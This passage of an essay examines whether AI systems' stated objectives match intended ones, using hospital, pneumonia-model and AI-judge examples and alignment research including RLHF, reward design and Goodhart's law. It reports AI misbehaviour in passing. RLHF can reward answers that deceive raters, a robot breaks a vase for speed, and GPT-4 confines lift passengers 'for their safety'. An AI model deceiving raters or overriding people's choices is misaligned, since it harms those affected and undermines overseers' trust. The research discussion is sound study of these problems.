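What people want from a decision can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and well informed, the person's interests, or moral values.

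In a hospital, these targets can lead to different decisions. Suppose a manager tells a system to keep readmissions within thirty days as low as possible. A system that obeyed literally could recommend turning away everyone who came back, when the manager wanted fewer people to need to come back. The old woman has refused a bed twice before, which may reveal that she prefers to go home. She might choose differently if she knew the odds of delirium on the ward and of a missed bleed at home, and even that choice might not be good for her. A system guided by moral values would also have to consider the next patient, who may need the bed more.

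Gabriel finds fairly clear agreement among AI researchers that systems should not follow instructions in an extremely literal way. But a system that follows people's intentions can also go wrong, because those intentions may be faulty, and people may not have formed any for a situation they didn't foresee. In a table based on Gabriel's work, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) lists problems with revealed preferences: people prefer some things that harm them, and they adapt their preferences to what they think they can get. For example, a woman who has lived with poor care for years may not ask for better.

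Gabriel favours aligning AI with human values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to use, and proposes defining them as the criteria people use in making choices that are not merely means to something else. Researchers could then study values more easily by asking people about choices they made according to them, but this does not settle what to do when two people's criteria conflict. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that researchers have mostly tried to align a system with a single operator, though people would have to agree on shared principles to prevent some from imposing their views on the rest.

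The intended objective, as defined here, is closest to what Gabriel calls intentions, including unspoken ones. A system could satisfy it completely and still harm the woman if the hospital really wanted empty beds. The second premise therefore requires both that the stated objective match the intended one and that the intended one be worth pursuing.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known medical case began in the mid-1990s, when a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset, a neural network gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression,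 a simpler statistical method. Another method was less accurate but produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

The pattern was real. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without it, they would have been in much greater danger.

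Some invented figures show the problem. Suppose 6% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, and 25% would die at home. A model that gives them a 6% risk is exactly right about what will happen if doctors carry on as before. In symbols, it estimates P(death | x), where x is everything on the patient's record, under the care such patients usually get. The decision to admit depends on a different quantity:

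P(death | x, treated at home) − P(death | x, admitted)

Admission lowers the asthmatic patients' risk by 19 percentage points, so they are among the people who most need a bed. A hospital that sent them home because their predicted risk was 6% would quadruple that risk.

The model correctly predicted what the project had asked for, the probability of death, but the doctors needed to know something else. More records of the same kind would only have reinforced the asthma rule. An ordinary test would not have exposed the fault either. The patients in the test set had received the same kind of care as those in the training set, so the rule would have improved the model's score.

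Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that whether the model is correct depends on its use. The original model is good for a health insurer, which wants to know how asthmatic patients fare under ordinary care. But it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

No patient came to harm, because the researchers judged the neural networks too risky to try on real patients. They had not seen the asthma rule inside a network, but Caruana and colleagues consider it certain that the networks had learned it too. The researchers knew how to remove that rule, for instance by retraining without the asthmatic patients. They were more worried about patterns that nobody had noticed. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers used logistic regression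 instead. It had also learned the asthma rule, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

Their caution looks justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues analysed 14,199 of the patients with a modern method whose parts people can inspect one at a time. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. Their readable model was also slightly more accurate than logistic regression and the other methods they tested, so on this dataset they did not have to give up accuracy to find the problem.

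### Judges who depart from the law

Everyone involved in the pneumonia project wanted fewer deaths, so nobody defended the asthma rule once someone noticed it. But lawyers have argued for centuries about the purpose of judging, so when a language model and a judge disagree, it can be unclear which of them has the wrong objective.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

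For a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, the same two researchers gave GPT-5 the case from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2022). In that experiment, 61 federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide a claim for damages after a car accident. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, both parties lived in the other state, and the judge had to choose which state's law applied. In half the versions of the case, the court was in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. In the other half, it was in South Dakota, which has a looser standard under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took that to be the state where both parties lived.

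Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* quotes the finding that GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Older or smaller models scored from 92% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) down to 50% (GPT-4.1).

As a test of accuracy, the study shows GPT-5 beating the judges by a wide margin. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French report on the study, compares the judges' record to a coin toss. Nobody would credit GPT-4.1 with wise discretion for scoring 50%, so the judges' score of 52% cannot by itself show that they were exercising any. The pattern of their decisions also gives some support to reading the scores as a measure of accuracy. If the judges had been using discretion, they should have departed from the law much more often under South Dakota's flexible standard than under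 Wyoming's rule, which leaves no room for it. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence of such a difference, although their 2021 draft had called the evidence stronger. Spamann and Klerman (2023) also report in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* that judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to decide by the place of the accident, as if they were following the older rule.

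But according to the 2021 draft, many of the judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. Because the states and the rules were balanced in this way, a judge who always ignored the cap would be legally correct about half the time. We would therefore expect a score near 50% from either random error or a policy of compensating injured people in full. The judges' lean towards plaintiffs suggests that at least some of them had such a policy.

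Posner and Saran defend departures of this kind in *Judge AI*. Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, quotes a passage in which they call the apparent weakness of human judges a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result (Norton, 2025). In *The art of judging in the era of AI*, Schwartz (2026) adds that the law often gives no single answer, since a judge may have to decide what is reasonable or proportionate. An AI system could reduce the variety of defensible answers without ever giving a wrong one.

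Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than professionals because it decided like students, and few people think that students judge better than professionals. This argument is weak because professionals may be better than students for other reasons and worse in this respect. In the older comparisons between experts and formulas, experience also did little to close the gap. Posner made a better argument in an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Language models learn from the "official story" of law, the reasons that judges publish, and have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind real decisions. If some of what judges do well never gets into their opinions, a model trained on those opinions will miss it.

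The two experiments support the discretion reading to different degrees. In the war crimes case, the judges responded to the individual defendant, as defenders of discretion want, though what makes a defendant sympathetic may have little to do with what he deserves. In the accident case, Klerman and Spamann found no sympathy effect. The judges' lean towards full compensation shows a purpose, but it doesn't show that they were entitled to pursue it, because a legislature that caps damages has already decided against full compensation. Judicial error or overreach explains the accident results at least as well as legitimate discretion does. Even so, the gap between 100% and 52% measures agreement with the law as the researchers read it, which is evidence of better judging only to someone who already thinks a judge's job is to follow the law strictly.

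Strictness is also not a fixed trait of language models. *JusticeAxis* (2026) tests current models on legal judgments and classifies each answer as closest to a reference judgment, an excessively rigid one, or one that uses discretion without grounds.

| Model | Reference | Too rigid | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
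| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

The three commercial models with the top scores made more rigid errors than ungrounded ones, as Posner's account would predict, but they made few errors of either kind. The weaker models made mostly ungrounded errors. Whoever writes the reference judgments for a benchmark like this still has to decide how much discretion a judge should use, which people have long disagreed about.

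### Would a capable system know what people meant?

The magic Wiener described followed requests literally, which today's language models mostly don't do. One objection to the whole argument is therefore that a system clever enough to take over high-stakes decisions will also be clever enough to work out their purpose.

There is good evidence that language models can work out a rule's purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments in which a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. For example, a rule forbids shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean, and somebody walks in wearing a brand-new pair. This goes against the rule's wording but not its purpose. People consider both when they judge whether he has violated the rule, and earlier studies found that language models' answers correlate very highly with people's, although the models'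 answers vary less than those of a comparable group of people.

The pneumonia network had no such ability. It was given a few dozen facts about each patient and a record of who died, none of which indicated the purpose of admission. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about asthma and intensive care, and if a doctor asked it whether asthmatic patients with pneumonia could safely stay at home, its answer might well be no. To that extent the objection is right, and examples from the 1990s are a poor guide to current systems.

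Some lawyers still doubt that models interpret well enough. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) disagree with scholars and judges who have used language models to settle the meaning of contracts and statutes, arguing that the models are not yet fit for judges' chambers. Behaviour is also often ambiguous evidence of what someone values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) sets up choices between AI agents in which a deeper value is always paired with a shallower preference. If a patient keeps choosing an honest, formal assistant over a tactful, chatty one, she may care about honesty or just dislike chat.

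Even a system that infers the intention perfectly, and so knows V, will choose the same action as before if its rule is still to take the action with the highest S. Knowing V affects the choice only if S rewards acting on it. Similarly, a lawyer who charges by the hour may understand that her client wants a quick settlement and still file another motion.

The objection works if we change S to "do what this person would want, judging by the evidence", because a better understanding of people then leads to both a higher score and better decisions. This is close to Russell's proposal, and it concedes his point, because it changes S rather than the system's skill. Developers of language models attempt something similar when they train models on people's preferences between answers. But as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes, a preference may be misinformed or harmful, and a person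 may click on a link without gaining anything from it. A model trained this way learns to produce what people approve of, which usually overlaps with what they intend but can differ from it.

Tests of comprehension are therefore not enough. A model that rules correctly on the new shoes can tell wording from purpose when asked about the difference. To test whether it acts on purposes, researchers would have to give it tasks in which serving the purpose lowers its score on the stated objective. Posner and Saran came close to such a test when they tried several kinds of prompt to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge, but none worked. Their experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o failed to understand how judges decide, or understood and decided by the law anyway. GPT-4o is also now an old model.

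### People with bad objectives

An AI system that understands what its user intends can also do harm if the intention is bad. In 2025 two young staff members of DOGE, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, pasted descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that hoped to offer visitors an inclusive experience, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. DOGE adopted the answers and terminated more than 1,400 grants.

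In May 2026 a federal court ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection. The government had tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, but the court pointed out that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Some of the answers were bizarre, and a better model might have given a different one about the whaling museum, but the criterion would still have been unlawful.

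Defenders of machines can fairly reply to cases like this that people also pursue bad objectives. Hospital managers can chase readmission figures without any software. The argument for trust requires only that a system's decisions do better on V than those of the people it would replace, even if its stated objective doesn't match V perfectly. If those people are themselves pursuing the wrong thing, the system may easily meet that standard.

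However, the comparison has to be made on V, and there people have an advantage that test scores don't measure. They bring purposes to a decision that nobody wrote down. The doctors who sent asthmatic patients to intensive care were acting on what they knew about asthma, and the danger came from a model that included those patients' good outcomes but not the care that produced them. People also differ from one another. Consistency helped formulas beat experts at prediction, but a formula with the wrong objective applies it just as consistently. One such system used in a hundred hospitals will fail the same kinds of patients in all of them, while a hundred physicians, each with their own mistaken priorities, will not.

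An AI system's objective is usually easier to find and change than people's habits or motives. The pneumonia researchers could correct the logistic regression model by editing one number, but no one can change a profession's habits that quickly. In the grants case, the judge could read the prompt, and Ascher notes that such direct evidence of discriminatory motive is extremely rare in constitutional litigation.

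## Why goals are hard to state completely

Being able to edit an objective helps only if someone knows what is missing from it. A hospital that found its system admitting too many low-risk patients could add the harms of a hospital stay to the stated objective and correct other omissions as it found them, but it would probably never finish. These omissions have several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

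### Cases nobody foresaw

In a 1958 article, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly keeps out cars, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it also keeps out bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature of general rules their *open texture*. A rule has clear cases and borderline cases where someone has to decide. Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, doubted that even the seemingly clear cases were settled. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but a ban meant to keep the park quiet and safe gives no reason to exclude it.

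The council could add exceptions for memorials and toys, but it would then have to say what counts as a toy. Much simpler instructions can also be incomplete. One task in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word. The description doesn't make clear what the program should do if the word is empty. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.6-Flash, a current model, translated this task into formal specifications, it produced 22 valid ones in 30 attempts, and 13 of those agreed with one another. When the model worked through two different languages, its answers agreed strongly within each language, but the dominant answers in the two languages conflicted over the empty word. A model can therefore answer an ambiguous question consistently, and the person who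 set the task may never learn that it was ambiguous.

Some lawyers hope that computers can close such gaps. In *The Legal Singularity* (2023), Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie foresee a "functionally complete" legal order, in which prediction and finely detailed rules replace vague standards, and practically every legal question has an immediate and just answer. Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, replies that this would move discretion rather than remove it. Someone would still choose which features of a case the system uses, what material it learns from, where the thresholds lie and how it handles exceptions. A hospital that sets its system to admit everyone above a 10% risk also exercises discretion, but it does so once, before seeing any of the patients.

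### Values, trade-offs and unspoken knowledge

Even with foresight, a hospital could not state its goals completely, because it has no measure for some of what matters. Hospitals count readmissions because their records already contain them, but few record whether an elderly patient comes home too frightened to go out alone. A survey could capture some of this, at a cost. Until someone runs one, a system that learns from the records has no data about that fear.

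Other aims can be measured, but people haven't agreed on how to weigh them against each other. In the emergency department example, a hospital stay did 1 unit of harm and a missed serious cause did 10. If a stay does h units of harm and a missed cause does m, admission is better when the risk p is above h/m, which is 10% in the example. A woman who thinks that losing her independence would make a stay three times as harmful as the hospital assumes should accept admission only above 30%. If her risk is 15%, the hospital's value of h favours admission and hers doesn't, even though everyone agrees about the medical facts. A system that maximises a number needs a value for h/m, and if patients, families and doctors have never agreed on one, whoever writes the objective chooses it for them.

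People also use knowledge that they can't put into words. Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how. An experienced nurse may likewise see that a patient isn't fit to go home before she can name a reason. Such judgments need checking, since in the bail study the judges' unrecorded impressions were mostly noise. But the nurse may still be right, and an objective written from the warning signs she can list will leave out part of what she knows.

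Goals are hardest to state completely when they depend on preferences that do not exist yet. Hart distinguished ignorance of future facts from what he called indeterminacy of aim. A council that banned vehicles to keep a park peaceful has not decided how much peace to give up for a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because it never thought of one. When a child arrives with one, the council has to choose, and the choice makes its aim more definite. Patients also form preferences that no earlier questionnaire could have recorded. A healthy woman may sincerely say that she would never want a feeding tube, and accept one years later when she faces the alternative.

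### What courts and customs add to a contract

Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts, which also don't cover every situation. People overlook things, drafting takes time, and there is little point in writing a condition that no court could check. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield compare this problem in contracts to the one in AI. They argue that contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply the missing terms.

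*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. An objective that covers only one aspect of a situation implicitly gives the others no value, so even a tiny gain in speed justifies breaking the vase. A removal worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because she knows that people value their vases and expects that if she broke it, her employer would be angry and perhaps make her pay. If they went to court, a judge could read into the contract a duty to take reasonable care, although neither party wrote one down.

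A reward function is the formula that scores a system's behaviour, and anything it omits has no effect on the score. Designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but only if they anticipate that the system might break them.

Language models have narrowed the gap since Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote. A model trained on a great deal of human text can supply many implied terms, such as that the robot should go around the vase, though it may understand an intention without acting on it. Better knowledge of customs doesn't replace courts, which settle disputes about what a term meant, make the party at fault pay, and guide later cases through their rulings. Even courts are of limited use for high-stakes decisions, because they can award money when a wrongly discharged patient dies but cannot reverse the death.

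### When an omission does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which an incomplete objective, which can sometimes be harmless, must cause harm. In its model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that people care about. Utility U, which corresponds to V here, is continuous and increases with every attribute. A constraint C limits which states are possible, and the attributes compete for shared resources because each one uses some up. People give a machine an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J < L, and the machine increases that objective as far as possible.

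If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on a measured attribute and raise its score, so the process would not have settled.

In the simplest case, 10 units of a resource, such as nursing hours, are divided between a measured good x and an unmeasured good y. The stated objective is S = x, but people's real objective is V = √x + √y. Because of the square roots, each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before.

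| Division (x, y) | Stated objective S | Intended objective V |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | 2 | 4.24 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 4.47 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 4.24 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 3.16 |

Moving from (5, 5) to (10, 0) doubles the score but cuts V from 4.47 to 3.16. A hospital that starts at (2, 8), however, gains at first because it was neglecting x. V rises until the division is even, then falls, and at (8, 2) it returns to its starting value. Anyone who judged the system by its early results would have concluded that the objective was sound.

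Here y cannot fall below zero, so the damage is limited. The main theorem concerns omitted attributes that can get much worse. It assumes, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually pushes utility to that level or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes people choose to measure and whatever method the machine uses.

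Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, all of which compete for users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. When the machine optimises revenue and engagement quality, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. Total utility also eventually falls when the machine optimises any other pair of attributes.

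The result depends on its assumptions. If x and y in the small example drew on separate budgets, raising x wouldn't reduce y. If V were 2x + y, then (10, 0) would be worth 20 and (5, 5) only 15, so neglecting y completely would be right. A system that stops early may do only good, as one starting from (2, 8) would if it stopped at (5, 5). The theorem also doesn't apply to a machine that must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, with a suitable objective, any gain in such a machine's score is a gain in utility. They admit that it's difficult to make a machine avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. In medicine it may be impossible, because admitting the woman and sending her home both change her life.

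*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, whose meta-review reports a concern about how well the results apply to real settings. One reviewer restated the theorem roughly as the claim that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region. In that form, the theorem assumes much of what it concludes. It is still a useful guide to what to check about a real system: whether the things left out of its objective compete with the things included, and how bad the omitted things could get. In a hospital, almost everything competes for beds and staff, so the first condition usually holds.

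### The stated goal as evidence

One remedy is to stop treating the stated objective as the definition of success. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted, to be read in the light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. By Bayes' rule,

P(true goal | stated goal, training setting) ∝ P(stated goal | true goal, training setting) × P(true goal)

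"Inverse Reward Design" assumes that a designer is likely to state a goal if it leads to behaviour in the training setting that serves her true goal well. In the paper's example, Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. A goal that forbids lava and a goal that ignores it would have produced identical behaviour on her maps, so the goal she stated gives no evidence about which she meant. The robot should consider both possible.

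The robot can be uncertain about its goal and still drive into the lava, because if it maximises its average score over the possible goals, it behaves as though it were certain of the average goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had it choose the route with the best worst-case score across the plausible goals. In simulation, a robot that took the stated goal literally often drove through lava, while a robot using this method mostly went around it. The method did less well when the stated goal relied on a classifier trained to recognise only grass, dirt and target, because the classifier could label lava as the target before the robot considered the possible goals.

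The same idea would help in the emergency department. If managers wrote "minimise missed illness" with very sick patients in mind, the instruction matches what they want for those patients. It is only weak evidence of what they want for a woman with a 4% risk, and a system that took this into account would refer her case to a person.

The method has drawbacks, however. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids an unexpected pot of gold. A hospital system that did the same might refer every unusual patient to a doctor, which is safe but saves little work. The method also requires the true goal, or something close to it, to be among the possibilities the system considers. The researchers' model treats designers' mistakes as random, but people tend to overlook the same kinds of things repeatedly. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up in which the system puts questions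 to the designer, also assumes that there is a true reward function she "knows implicitly", so the method can recover an intention she failed to write down only if she has already formed it.

### Asking and learning from people

The *assistance game* formalizes Russell's proposal for machines that stay unsure what people want. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the machine's action a_R and a goal θ. Only the person knows θ at the start, so the machine has to infer it from what she does.

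Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a machine assigns a 70% chance that the woman with the 4% risk would be content at home, where discharge is worth −0.4, and a 30% chance that she dreads being alone at night, which makes discharge worth −2. Admission is worth −1 either way. Without asking her, the system should choose discharge, which is worth −0.88 on average. If it asks first and then does what suits her, the average rises to −0.58. Asking therefore improves the expected result by 0.30, and the system should ask unless the drawbacks of asking outweigh that gain. A system already certain of θ would calculate that asking is worth nothing.

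Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures. A player sees the plan of a house, and the assistant has to work out from her actions what she is building. A standard trial-and-error training method failed because the assistant lost points for misplaced blocks and so learned to build almost nothing. The successful method trained a network to predict the player's goal and next actions, then used those predictions to plan.

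With a simulated player, this assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. Real participants rated the first assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's 1.7, and an expert human helper's 4.0. Participants were impressed by how the first assistant learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

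The results depended on a good model of how people behave. Simulated players that pursued the goal almost perfectly were poor predictors of real players, who are slower and make mistakes, so the researchers combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions. An assistant with a wrong model of people will misread what they do. The participants also had a finished plan in front of them, so the game tested how well the assistant could discover a goal that was already settled. A patient deciding about a feeding tube has no such plan, and a system's questions may help form the preference it is trying to learn.

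Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with another model judging whether the assistant completed a task described in writing. This would reward clarifying questions, but the written description could be incomplete in all the ways that instructions to the assistant are.

Most language models learn instead from people's preferences between answers, by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. The method suits tacit knowledge, since the nurse could reject a bad discharge plan without explaining what is wrong with it. But raters can judge only what they notice. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can approve an answer that deceives them, and training then rewards the deception. Rating single answers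 also discourages questions, because raters rarely find a question as satisfying as a confident reply. Raters judging a medical recommendation also don't see what later happens to the patient.

### Written principles

Developers also give language models written principles, which come closest to Hart's rules. In "constitutional AI", a method from Anthropic, a model criticises its own answers against a principle chosen at random from a list, then revises them. Developers train a new model on the revisions. A model then judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and those judgements guide further training. The principles can be broad, and the model applies them case by case, so nobody has to foresee every situation.

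Someone, or something, still has to interpret a stated goal. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 ran an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. Passengers had mentioned a deadly epidemic and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their safety. It later released them on the grounds that confinement was becoming the greater harm. The first law can be read to support both decisions.

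Courts have ways of limiting this freedom that AI training mostly lacks. They follow precedent, rank some laws above others, refuse to apply a provision where the result would be absurd, and can strike down a criminal law for being too vague. They can also consult records of legislative debates to learn what a rule was for. He et al. tested two methods modeled on legal practice: rewriting rules that produced disagreement, and instructing interpreters how to read them. On 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real conversations with chatbots, both methods made a panel of interpreters significantly more consistent. Consistency is useful, but a panel can still agree on a bad reading, and a rule rewritten until everyone reads it the same way may have lost the flexibility that made it useful.

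The largest test of such principles, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), covers cases where they conflict. The researchers started from 3,307 values that models express in conversation, took random pairs, and generated requests that bring the two values into conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers gave more than 300,000 such requests to twelve models from four companies and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The models diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases.

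Models from different companies follow different principles, so some disagreement between them is expected. A comparison of five OpenAI models is more informative because OpenAI trained all five to follow the same published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was itself one of the five, judged the answers. By majority vote, they found fault with all five answers to 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and to 5.1% of requests on which the five models strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues think many of these requests expose contradictions in the specification, since five quite different answers ought to include an acceptable one if it exists. Some requests may just be hard, and the researchers designed all of them to cause trouble, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users encounter gaps in the specification.

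The judges' disagreements with each other are stronger evidence of open texture. Given the full specification and the same answer, each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the principles. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes how, in training, the people who rate answers and the training algorithms have to arbitrate where principles conflict or leave gaps, which gives them substantial discretion. Markou describes the same shift of discretion in law, but raters, unlike court judges, usually don't have to publish their reasons.

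The HumanEval study suggests a more modest use for such disagreement. Comparing the two languages identified one specific decision, what to do with an empty word, that the user could then make. Before a system treats anyone, a hospital could similarly run its written policy through several interpreters and ask doctors about the cases where the interpreters differ. This would still miss cases that every interpreter misreads in the same way.

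### Goals that are only good enough

Most goals that people give one another are incomplete, and most work get done anyway. A defender of AI systems can fairly say that a stated objective doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough. The notation for the cost of a wrong objective shows one way to make this exact. Suppose S and V never differ by more than ε for any action the system could take. Then

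V(a_S) ≥ S(a_S) − ε ≥ S(a_V) − ε ≥ V(a_V) − 2ε

so the loss L is at most 2ε. Small errors in the objective then lead only to small losses, and no one has to write down everything that matters.

This requirement is hard to meet because it covers "any action the system could take". An objective may match V closely for everything doctors normally do and still be badly wrong about an action no doctor would consider. If S overrates that action enough, a system that searches all its options for the highest score will find it. A close match on past decisions is therefore not sufficient, and real systems built on proxies have failed in this way.

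Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe another method, in which people give the machine an objective that covers the attributes they care about most at the moment, and change it as the situation changes. The objective then doesn't have to match what people want in every situation. In the example with 10 units, a hospital at (2, 8) should reward x, because another unit of x is then worth more than another unit of y. At (5, 5) the two are worth the same, and someone has to stop the machine or change its objective. If people do this in time, every step is an improvement.

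People must be able to see how y is doing, even if they can't express it as a number for the machine. The machine must change the world slowly enough for people to notice and respond, and it must not hinder them from changing its objective. It must also be efficient, meaning it sacrifices y only when doing so gains some x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without this last assumption, the only strategy safe in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately.

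A hospital can meet these conditions for some decisions. If a system schedules routine check-ups and patients complain about waiting times, managers can change the objective the next week with little harm done. But if a system discharges frail patients, the harm may appear only months later, in a nursing home that doesn't report back to the emergency department, and by then the system may have discharged hundreds more.

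## What happens when a stand-in measure is optimised

A hospital can't wait months to learn how its discharged patients fared, so it will probably judge a system by something it can count sooner, such as readmissions within thirty days. The second premise holds only if such a proxy still matches the intended objective once a system starts choosing whatever scores highest on it.

### Goodhart's law

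In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone tries to use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, where past figures suggested that governments could steer the economy through the quantity of money, but the relationship broke down when they tried. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

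Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too strong as a general rule. If a hospital sets a target for infections and its staff respond by washing their hands, the infection rate is still a good measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" (2018), distinguish several ways a proxy can diverge from its target. Chance measurement error alone is enough to cause a divergence, because the option with the highest score is likely to be one whose error happened to be favourable.

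A system can also push a proxy outside its observed range. Suppose that among hospitals where patients stay four to eight days on average, those with shorter stays have healthier patients because they are better organised. We can't infer from this how healthy patients would be at a hospital that sends everyone home after one day.

Sometimes the proxy is only an effect of the target. Patients who recover well seldom come back, so a low readmission rate can be a sign of good care. But a hospital can also get a low rate by turning returning patients away, which doesn't make anybody healthier.

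People who know the measure can change what they do to suit it. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, in "What's Measured Is What Matters" (2006), report that when the English health service told hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours, some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them in time.

These failures need different repairs. More data reduces chance error, but it would not have brought the patients in from the ambulances.

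### The best-looking of many options

Chance error is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose a system compares n treatments that are all equally good, so each has a true value of 0. It estimates each value with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the system recommends the treatment with the highest one. The probability that all n estimates fall below x is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single one does. If φ is the bell-shaped density of a single error, the average of the highest estimate is

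E[highest] = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

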